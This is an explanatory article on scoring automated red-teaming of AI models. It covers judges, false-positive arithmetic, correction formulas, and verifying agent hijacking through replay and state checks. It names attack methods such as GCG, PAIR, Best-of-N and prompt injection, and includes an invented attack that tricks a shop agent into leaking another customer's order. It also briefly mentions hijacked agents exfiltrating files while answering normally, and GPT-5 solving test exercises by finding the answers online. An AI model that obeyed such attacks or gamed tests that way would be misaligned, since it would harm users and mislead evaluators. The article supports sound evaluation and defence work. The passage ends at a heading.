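# Scoring automated red-teaming by the precision of its findings

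## What does an automated red-teaming pipeline produce, and what counts as a finding?

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its failures before anyone can exploit them. Security teams have long done this to computer networks, and teams that test AI systems try to make a model give dangerous instructions, leak private data or act against its operator's wishes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, costly and hard to scale. Developers have automated much of the work. In automated red teaming, a program, usually a language model, writes the attacks, and another program checks the results. A single run can include hundreds of thousands of attacks.

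An automated red-teaming pipeline produces a list of claims about the system it tests, and people then have to decide which ones to act on. The list's value depends heavily on what its makers count as a finding, which varies a good deal in practice.

### One attack, from first message to repair

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out the basic design. One language model generates test questions, the model under test replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. Working pipelines add several steps after these. An invented example shows all the steps. An online shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up orders and answer questions about them, and wants to know how the agent can fail.

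The testers first write down what would count as failure. A textbook chapter on AI measurement, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, recommends a written specification with the categories of attack, a minimum number of tests in each, a range of difficulty and a rubric for scoring replies. The shop's testers settle on twenty goals, such as making the agent reveal another customer's order.

The attacker model, the language model that writes or adapts the attacks, writes a message. The sender claims to be collecting a parcel for a neighbour, gives an order number and asks what is in the box. Each try of this attack against the target agent is called an attempt. The agent looks up the order and replies with the neighbour's name, address and purchases. A judge, the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, compares the reply with the goal and marks the attempt as a success.

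Each finding the pipeline produces is a claim that the target has a particular flaw, together with the evidence for it. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, list what a finding contains on the platform of their security company, Dreadnode. Each one has a severity level, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, the attacking prompt and the reply, the attack method, tags for industry security frameworks and a link to the full record of the conversation. The software fills in every field, including severity, but a human reviewer can change the classification afterwards.

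The attacker model will have obtained the same leak many times with different stories, so a de-duplication step groups successes that seem to share an underlying cause. Suppose the judge marked 60 successes and this step groups them into ten findings. The pipeline sends all ten to the shop's security staff. A finding becomes a report once it reaches someone who must decide what to do about it.

The next step is triage, which means checking reports, ranking them and passing them on for repair. This takes skilled people, and their workload has grown as reports have become easier to write. In the parcel story, a member of staff opens the order database, confirms that the order belongs to someone else and repeats the attack. The shop now has a verified finding, because the evidence no longer depends on the judge that first flagged it. An engineer then changes the lookup tool so that it returns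 only orders on the logged-in customer's account, and the testers run the attack again to check the repair.

In practice, the counts fall sharply from candidate to patch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes figures for a programme that uses those models to search open-source software for security flaws. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. The software's maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 sent directly to them without the firms' review. The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. Anthropic says human triage and review limit the speed of the whole process.

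### Model behaviour and the software around it

The shop's leak could be explained by the model's behaviour, since the agent acted on a story about a neighbour, or by the software around the model, since the lookup tool gave any order to anyone who asked. Behavioural failures include jailbreaks (prompts that make a model do what its training should make it refuse), prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) and misaligned conduct (acting against the developer's or operator's intentions). Software failures include missing permission checks and errors in how a program handles memory.

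Claims about software usually have a more reliable test. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searches software for vulnerabilities. The researchers place a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask a model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis, tests it by running the program, and then either states that no bug exists or submits a report with a working demonstration. For memory errors, the researchers can also use AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it should not. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and the makers confirmed every one.

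A crash detector establishes that an error exists, but not whether it is a security problem, and some reported software flaws turn out not to be errors at all. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) retells the experience of Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of five findings from Anthropic's model, three were false, one was a bug without security consequences and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are a very small sample, but the questions Garrity lists for maintainers, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether the flaw falls inside the project's security boundary, require knowledge of the project that no crash detector provides.

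Testers of model behaviour must first define what counts as a failure. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares the task to looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true criterion for success, such as an expert ruling on whether a reply breaks a company's policy, from the judge that stands in for it. Even the true criterion can be unclear. They examined ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, arguably in seven, and not in the other two.

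A model's behaviour also changes from one run to the next. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saw a model refuse to look for security flaws in a project and later agree, although the code was identical and only an irrelevant detail of the set-up had changed. OpenAI (2026) accounts for this variability in its safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports and is separate from its bounty for security flaws. To qualify, an attack that hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time. Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues from its AI reward programme but still encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

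### Counting attempts and counting flaws

Suppose the shop's run made 1,000 attempts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful, here 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Some studies instead report the share of goals with at least one success. If the 60 successes fell across eight of the shop's twenty goals, the ASR would be 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the counting rule can change the ASR, using a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries at each goal and the other had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

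Prevalence is the share of attempts that truly succeed, before any judging. To learn it, the shop's staff would have to read all 1,000 exchanges. Say they do so and find 40 true successes, a prevalence of 4%. The judge caught 36 of these, missed four, and wrongly marked another 24 attempts as successes. Srivastava and colleagues sort red-team verdicts in this way, into true positives (36 here), false positives (24), false negatives (4) and true negatives (the remaining 936). Two measures follow:

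precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The judge's precision on attempts is 36/60, or 60%, and its recall is 36/40, or 90%. The pipeline as a whole is scored on flaws instead of attempts. Its precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and its recall is the share of the target's real flaws that it found. Staff have to check the reports during triage anyway, and those checks also give the precision. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires the number of flaws that nobody has found, which testers know only when they have planted the flaws themselves.

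### Where "real" begins

Measuring precision also requires deciding what counts as a "real" finding. Triage staff can rarely label a report simply true or false, and their verdicts fall into five grades. The shop's ten reports might divide as follows.

| Grade | Invented example | Reports | Precision if "real" begins here |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The agent gives a customer's name and address, but has made up both | 3 | – |
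| True but harmless | The agent recites the public returns policy in a rude tone | 2 | 70% |
| Duplicate | The agent leaks an order through a missing check that staff already know about | 2 | 50% |
| Real and minor | The agent confirms that an order number exists, and nothing more | 2 | 30% |
| Real and severe | The agent reveals another customer's name, address and purchases | 1 | 10% |

Precision falls from 70% to 10% across the rows, although the pipeline, the attacks and the reports stay the same. Published rules differ on what counts as a finding. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. Google (2023) ruled out issues it already knew about and harms people could already cause with other tools. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) are less strict in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming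 for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where they treat a model's invention of realistic personal data as relevant to security because plausible fakes can mislead people. By that standard, even the shop's three false reports might count as real findings.

Anthropic's published rate depends on this choice. The 6,009 confirmed findings are 94.2% of those the firms reviewed, which Anthropic calls the true positive rate. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix, so "real" begins at the second grade. The practical reason is that the firms deliver their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report. The rate also covers only the reviewed findings, and the programme gives priority to critical and high-severity ones, so the precision of the other 31,590 candidates could be quite different.

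Garrity doubted an earlier version of the rate, 91.4%, because Anthropic's public ledger then held more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details creates a new one, and fixes lag far behind reports. Still, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November 2026, mainly because it discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings.

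### How volume became the usual score

The habit of scoring by volume goes back to the first large experiments. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks written by human testers with the paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The same year, Perez and colleagues had a model write half a million questions for a chatbot. Their classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, which gave 18,444 failures. Using a model was attractive because it could write more test cases than the people earlier testing had relied on. Perez and colleagues also measured how varied the questions were, and they warned that a classifier with many false positives should only flag candidates for further checking.

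Many attack methods followed, and their inventors tested them in incompatible ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups and found that one neglected setting, the length of the target's reply, could change the ASR by up to 30%. To make results comparable, they built a shared benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours and used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Their "primary measure" of a method's success was ASR, which they defined as the percentage of test cases that elicit a given behaviour.

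Attack success rate (ASR) was a reasonable choice for a benchmark. A benchmark fixes its list of behaviours in advance, so nobody has to work out whether two successes expose the same flaw, and comparing methods requires a common number. A pipeline that searches a live product for unknown flaws has no such list, but ASR has become the usual score there too. Stanford AIMS Lab calls it the dominant metric in red-teaming studies. Dheekonda and colleagues still lead with an ASR of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout model, even though their platform records severity and evidence for every finding.

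An ASR, like a plain count of findings, rises with every success the judge marks, and it is the same whether seven of the shop's ten reports are real or only one. An experiment by Wei and colleagues gives a first indication of what a system's owners lose when they score a pipeline by how much it reports. Their pipeline found 47 validated flaws in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, across all six categories of failure they tested. When they removed the limit on the number of prompts, the count rose to 52, but their measure of search efficiency fell from 4.7 to 1.1. When they instead removed the rule that made the search cover every category, the pipeline still found 44 flaws, but they were all in two of the six categories.

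## Why do so many reported successes turn out to be false?

Attacks on a well-defended system mostly fail, and the judge can mistake any failed attempt for a success. In the shop's run, it did so for only 2.5% of the failed attempts, but these mistakes made up 40% of the successes it reported.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

A judge's precision depends on the prevalence of true successes, the judge's recall, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as successes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

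precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, use this formula to explain a problem they had while building a platform that attacks software to find its weaknesses. Their red-teaming tool reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that the scorer counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase from the request.

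The worked example uses illustrative values, not measurements. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 (5%) truly succeed. The judge's recall is 0.9, so it marks 45 of them as successes. Its false-positive rate is 0.3, so it also marks 285 of the 950 failures as successes. Only 45 of the 330 reported successes are real, a precision of about 14%. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is 33%, more than six times the true rate.

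The same judge would have much higher precision on a test set where half the attempts succeed. In the table, the judge's recall stays at 0.9 while the other two values change.

| Prevalence | Precision at a false-positive rate of 30% | Precision at a false-positive rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 20% | 43% | 88% |
| 5% | 14% | 61% |
| 1% | 3% | 23% |

Precision therefore falls as developers make a target safer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. At a prevalence of 5%, a pipeline with this recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.5% for nine in ten of its reported successes to be real.

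### Adding a second judge

A common remedy is a second judge that checks only the attempts the first judge marked as successes. Noumi and colleagues give theirs a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, again as illustrative values. It keeps about 38 of the 45 true successes and about 29 of the 285 false ones, so precision rises to about 57%. This requires 330 extra model calls, but staff then have 67 reported successes to check instead of 330. The second judge also rejects some true successes, so overall recall drops from 90% to about 77%.

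The calculation assumes that the two judges err independently, meaning the second is no more likely to be wrong about a reply when the first is wrong about it. Two prompts to the same model probably break this assumption, since the same features of a reply will mislead both. If the second judge repeats the first one's verdict on half of the 330 attempts, about 42 true successes and 157 false ones survive, and precision is only 21%. If it repeats every verdict, precision stays at 14% despite the extra calls. Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend a second judge that differs in an important way, such as a model from another provider, a different type of evidence, or a fixed rule that tests something the first model cannot fake.

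*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as successful only if three automated evaluators, all using the same model, agree. One rates how far the reply complies, another whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and the third how much of the harmful content listed in a rubric it contains. When the team compared the results with hand labels for 600 attempts, they found that the evaluators had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones, rising to 33% in biology. Missing more real jailbreaks may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false reports when skilled people have to spend time on each report, but on a leaderboard that ranks companies' safeguards, every missed jailbreak makes a model look safer than it is.

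### Attempts the judge cannot score

Some attempts give the judge nothing it can assess, because the call to the target fails, the provider's filter blocks the reply, or the reply arrives in a format the judge cannot read. Noumi and colleagues report that most red-teaming tools record these attempts as failures without documenting that they do so, and they confirmed the practice in PyRIT, a widely used open-source toolkit. They also include hedged, partly compliant replies among these attempts.

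Noumi and colleagues expect real successes to go unscored more often than real failures, because a provider's filter is most likely to activate when the target has started to comply. Missing scores would do little damage if the two rates were equal. Suppose, in the example above, that 20% of the true successes and 5% of the failures cannot be scored. Ten of the 50 true successes never reach the judge. It marks 36 of the remaining 40 as successes, along with 271 failures, so its recall over the whole run is 72% instead of 90% and its precision is 12%.

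These percentages are invented, and Noumi and colleagues do not measure how often the problem occurs. But their argument for its direction is plausible, and the hidden cases could include some of the most serious ones. Noumi and colleagues recommend a separate verdict of "unscoreable", counted separately in the results. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, similarly left a whole attack out of its scores. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks but report results for eleven, because they found a limitation in how their evaluator handled the other one.

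### Many tries at the same goal

When one marked success is enough for a goal to count as met, false successes build up over repeated tries just as real ones do. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of marking at least one of 100 harmless replies as a success. If the shop tried each of its twenty goals 100 times and the agent never failed, about 13 goals would still appear to have been met. This formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, so the number would be lower if they clustered on a few goals.

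Best-of-N, a popular attack, makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries again, sometimes thousands of times. With 10,000 tries per request, even a judge that is wrong about only one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success. Timm and colleagues guard against this by calling a jailbreak universal only if it works on more than 75% of the goals in a field such as chemistry, which scattered mistakes are very unlikely to produce.

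### What people found when they read the replies

The earliest automated judges searched for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. In 2024 Souly, Lu and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark and scoring method intended to replace such crude tests. According to *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), StrongREJECT showed that earlier studies had overstated their success rates and that many apparent successes were empty or incoherent. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that StrongREJECT's judge checks whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is.

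*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a real test that comes close to the 5% example. The researchers attacked two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GCG, a method that adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request. One researcher read all 1,040 replies and judged 48 (4.6%) to be real successes. The team then gave the same replies to eight automated judges. The table shows four of these judges: a search for refusal phrases, Meta's Llama Guard 3 safety classifier, the classifier released with HarmBench, and OpenAI's moderation filter.

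| Judge | Successes marked | Real ones among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 60% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% | 94% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 56% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 27% |

The false-positive rates behind these results range from 0.6% to 4.5%, far below the 30% that Noumi and colleagues assumed. Most of the replies were easy to judge, and all eight judges rejected 918 of them. Even so, between 18% and 78% of the successes in the table were false. The moderation filter reads only the reply, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The results cover one attack on two old models. One person labeled the replies, so another person would probably get somewhat different percentages.

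*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a larger and more discouraging check. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers took 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks:

- direct prompting, which sends the plain request many times;
- GCG;
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its string of characters;
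- PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request;
- Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 tries per request.

A classifier from the StrongREJECT project screened the outputs for harm. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged outputs from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or above as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers, who first had to pass a short quiz, to rate the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

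Only 1,437 (22%) of the outputs that the classifier had marked as successes were harmful by this standard, so the other 78% were false successes. The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but it has swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.

The researchers next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled outputs, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. The judges averaged 57% according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a caption. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on direct prompting of one Llama model. Moving the threshold at which a judge calls an output harmful did not solve the problem, because the scores of harmful and harmless outputs overlapped heavily.

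Judges may be right more often in an ordinary run than these figures suggest, because the labelled outputs were all ones that the StrongREJECT classifier had accepted, and it had already removed most of the plain refusals that judges find easy. The accuracy tests also used an artificial half-and-half mix, so 57% is not an estimate of precision. Nobody labelled the outputs that the classifier rejected, so the number of real successes it missed is unknown.

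The results are more informative about second judges, because the four judges saw only outputs that another judge had already marked, as in a two-stage pipeline. If one of them were right about 57% of both the harmful and the harmless outputs, using it as a second judge on the whole collection would raise precision from 22% to about 27%, a much smaller improvement than in the illustrative calculation.

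Mistakes shared between judges probably explain many of the false successes. On outputs that every other judge had got wrong, three judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only about 17% to 30% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. Some of these outputs could have been mislabelled by humans, which would make every judge appear wrong at once, but the drop is so large that the errors are unlikely to be independent.

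The labels also measure whether the model complied, not whether its output could be used to cause harm. If a model tried to give bomb-making instructions but got the chemistry wrong, the labellers could still call the output harmful. A company that worries only about instructions that work would therefore find even fewer real successes.

The judge's mistakes can change which attack appears strongest. The researchers corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest, apparently because its thousands of tries gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. The correction may somewhat understate Best-of-N's success, because it assumes that each success rests on a single flagged output. An attack with so many tries can produce several flagged outputs for one request, and the more it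 produces, the more likely it is that at least one is real. The researchers advise testers to collect several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. An attack that learns from a judge's verdicts, such as GCG-REINFORCE, may also learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

### The same replies under different judges

Owners of AI systems often rely on ready-made scanners, which come with their own judges. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results of one scanner, Garak, depend on the judge used. Garak is a popular open-source tool that sends prepared attacks to a model and scores the replies, mostly with fixed rules such as searches for particular words. The researchers ran 25 categories of its attacks three times against each of three models, which produced about 23,000 replies. They then had a language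 model, Grok-4.1, judge the same replies.

Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one. To estimate which was more often right, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges agreed with this verifier 72% of the time and Grok 89%. The attack success rate for a category could vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge.

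The 72% and 89% measure agreement with another language model, which could share some of Grok's mistakes. As a check, one of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, and the verifier matched 93% of the labels. Ten of its 14 errors were false successes. The disagreements can go in either direction, so the study is evidence that scanner results are unstable, not that they are always too high.

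Garak's simple rules agreed with the verifier more often than Grok did in four of the 22 categories, so an owner need not replace every judge. Replacing the judges where agreement would improve most raised agreement to 88.6% and added $1.66 to a scan that costs about $15. A majority vote among three language models did no better than the best of them alone (88% against 89%), which again suggests that adding similar judges helps little.

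Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions of success. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama-3 for a fake news story, it wrote an absurd one about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's filter flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. The cut-off on a scoring scale can matter just as much. When one judge rated replies from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

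Few studies settle the definition of harmfulness in advance. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR). Only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none.

### How much better are newer judges?

One reply is that the worst results come from crude or outdated judges. The best evidence for this is Mu's comparison of six judges on two collections of human-labelled replies. Five of the judges used the same language model, so the differences between them came mainly from their methods. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one collection and 95% of the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, with 89.5% and 93% agreement. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did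 worse.

JADES and one of the two collections came from the same team, which might have favoured JADES. But JADES also came first on the other collection, which came from a competing judge's developers. Wan and colleagues likewise found that the judge closest to their human labels was a language model with written criteria for harm.

A judge can have high accuracy but poor precision. On the second collection, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but only 65% of the successes it marked were real. About 22% of the replies in that collection were successful jailbreaks, and attacks on a well-defended target may succeed much less often. The table applies the judges' measured error rates to 1,000 attempts, of which 5% succeed.

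| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | True successes marked | False successes marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 11.7% | 38 | 111 | 25% |
| JADES | 92% | 3.9% | 46 | 37 | 55% |
| FAR.AI's three evaluators | 76% | 2.3% | 38 | 22 | 64% |

These projections are rough. Mu's second collection contains no refusals, while a real run would contain many, so the first two judges might make proportionally fewer mistakes in a real run. But new attacks or target models might produce replies that confuse them more. If the projections are about right, good modern judges do much better than the 14% in the opening example, yet a third to a half of the successes they report on a well-defended target would still be false.

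Some published checks are too limited to show whether a judge is reliable. *SIRAJ* (2025), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports that its judge agreed with human labels in 94 of 100 cases. If only five of those attacks had succeeded, a judge that never reported a success would have agreed in 95. Developers should therefore publish recall and false-positive rates separately, preferably for each target and attack.

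Maple and colleagues used a multi-stage judge and checked it against 859 human-labelled replies, but they still report that language-model judges tend to call safe replies unsafe. Three of the eight models they tested appeared safer under attack than without one, which they say could reflect the evaluator's behaviour, real robustness or a failure to understand the disguised requests. However, people can be fairly consistent when they have a detailed standard. Nine reviewers who each judged the same 40 replies reached an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict.

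### Correcting the rate

Testers who know how often their judge is wrong can estimate the true success rate. The simplest method, used in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision. In the opening example, 33% × 13.6% gives 4.5%. The estimate is slightly below the true 5% because the method removes the false successes without adding back the five real ones that the judge missed. Precision changes with prevalence, so testers must remeasure it for each attack and target.

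Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a solution in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The derivation, which also appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), starts from the two sources of reported successes:

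reported ASR = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (reported ASR − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the example's values, this is (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.03 / 0.60, which recovers the true rate of 5%.

The result is very sensitive to errors in the inputs when the judge is poor. If the testers believed that the false-positive rate was 32% instead of 30%, they would get 1.7%, and if they believed it was 28%, they would get 8.1%. The denominator, recall minus the false-positive rate, is known as Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero, the value for a judge that is no better than chance. An accuracy of 57% on an evenly split sample corresponds to a J of only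 0.14, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies any error in the numerator by about seven.

Comparing models adds another risk, because a judge's errors can differ from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one gets an ASR of 60% and the other 46%. Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for both systems would not remove the gap. In Fiedler's test with exam questions, this shortcut even made the more accurate of two models appear worse, with apparently high confidence.

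A method called prediction-powered inference avoids the need to know the error rates in advance. People label a small random sample of the attempts, the judge labels all of them, and the sample shows how far the judge's count is off. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula, which in the terms used here is:

estimated true rate = judge's rate on all attempts + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

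Suppose staff read 100 of the 1,000 attempts and find five real successes where the judge marked 33. The judge's rate on that sample is 28 percentage points too high. Subtracting 28 points from its 33% rate on the full run gives an estimated success rate of 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of machine labels to estimate how often a model fails.

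The benefit again depends on the judge's accuracy. With this poor judge, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, while the 100 human labels alone would give 2.2, so the shop would do better to ignore the machine labels. If the judge's false-positive rate were 1% instead of 30%, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 1.4 points. A refined version of the method, PPI++, adjusts the weight of the machine labels to make the estimate as precise as possible.

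Hand-labelling a random sample is therefore worthwhile whatever the judge's quality, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the true success rate and shows whether the machine labels add any information. But a corrected rate applies only to the run as a whole. The shop can learn from it that about 50 of its 1,000 attempts succeeded, but not which of the 330 attempts marked as successes were real. To find that out, staff need separate evidence about each finding, for example from repeating the attack or checking what the agent did.

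## How can a failure be verified when the system behaves randomly?

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The shop's agent might therefore reveal a neighbour's order today and refuse tomorrow, even with the same message, model and lookup tool. If a member of staff repeats the attack and it fails, the report could be false, or the leak could be real but happen only, say, one time in three.

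### What one transcript can show

To measure how often a model's answer changes, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). A judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one verdict. At temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to small differences in the processors' arithmetic and to the judge, which was responsible for at least nine of the 81 changes in one model.

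A single successful attempt is statistically compatible with any true success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. A pipeline also makes thousands of attempts and reports only the successes. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* (2024) points out that a system that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail, on average, once in 100 guesses. The transcript of that failure would look the same as one from a flaw that occurs every time.

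A single refusal is weak evidence too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B without any jailbreak. When the model gave its most likely reply, a judge marked that reply harmful for 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 random samples per query, 74% of the queries had produced at least one reply the judge marked harmful. Some of these are probably the judge's mistakes, since more samples give it more chances to make one. But the same judge flagged only 18% of the queries for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

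### Five forms of proof

The table lists the main forms of proof from weakest to strongest, in an order that suits findings about what an agent did. The fourth form is usually unavailable for findings about what a model wrote.

| Form of proof | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's verdict | Which attempts deserve a closer look | Whether the success is real |
| Human reading | Whether a reply breaks a written rule | Whether the reply's facts are true, and how often it occurs |
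| Repeated replay | How often the attack gets the same result | Whether that result is a failure at all |
| A check of the environment's state | Whether an action took place, such as a payment | Harmful text, and attacks that nearly worked |
| A self-contained reproducer | Whether others can obtain the failure from a clean start | Whether the owner should care |

Human readers can correct many of a judge's mistakes, but a transcript may not contain the information they need. Someone reading the shop's chat log cannot tell a real customer's address from an invented one. A hijacked agent can also send a file to an attacker and then give the user an ordinary answer, so the final reply contains no trace of the harm.

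Replaying an attack estimates how often it succeeds, but the judge may make the same mistake each time. If it scores a refusal as a success on all ten replays, the pipeline will report a 100% reproduction rate for a flaw that does not exist.

When the system is an agent, testers can avoid most of these problems by checking what it changed. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes simulated applications, such as email and banking, that keep a record of all their data. Each attacker's goal comes with a formal test of that record. For example, if the goal is to send money to the attacker, the test checks the record for that payment.

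In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) add safeguards to this approach. Their benchmark has nine simulated websites, each reset to a fixed starting state before every run. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, another whether it carried out the attacker's goal, and a third whether an earlier harmful effect has since disappeared. The check for the attacker's goal must be false at the start, so that a message already in the outbox cannot count as a success, and it must still be true at the end. Neither the agent's account nor a language-model judge affects the result.

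State checks tend to miss successful attacks because they require an exact result. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attack that tells an agent to forward all unread emails to an outside address. If the agent leaves out one email or misspells the address, AgentDojo's check records a failed attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent obeys the attacker but makes a transfer to the wrong account, so the goal is not completed. Its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions recorded no successful attacks, but this doesn't prove that the agent resists them, because the transcripts showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing.

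These misses lower recall much more than precision, but a state check is software and can be wrong. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that CAISI staff had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them. A passed check also does not show how the agent passed it. In separate tests of hacking skill, CAISI found three cases where GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding the answer online. Testers of hijacking attacks can partly guard against this by running the same task without the attack to see whether the agent takes the suspicious action anyway.

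A self-contained reproducer contains everything another person needs to reproduce the failure: the starting state, the model version and settings, the attack, and a program that checks the result. Huang and colleagues' test cases contain most of these parts. One run is often enough for a memory error in ordinary software, but with a language model the result is the rate at which the failure occurs, so the recipient also needs to know how many times to run the reproducer.

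### How many replays are enough?

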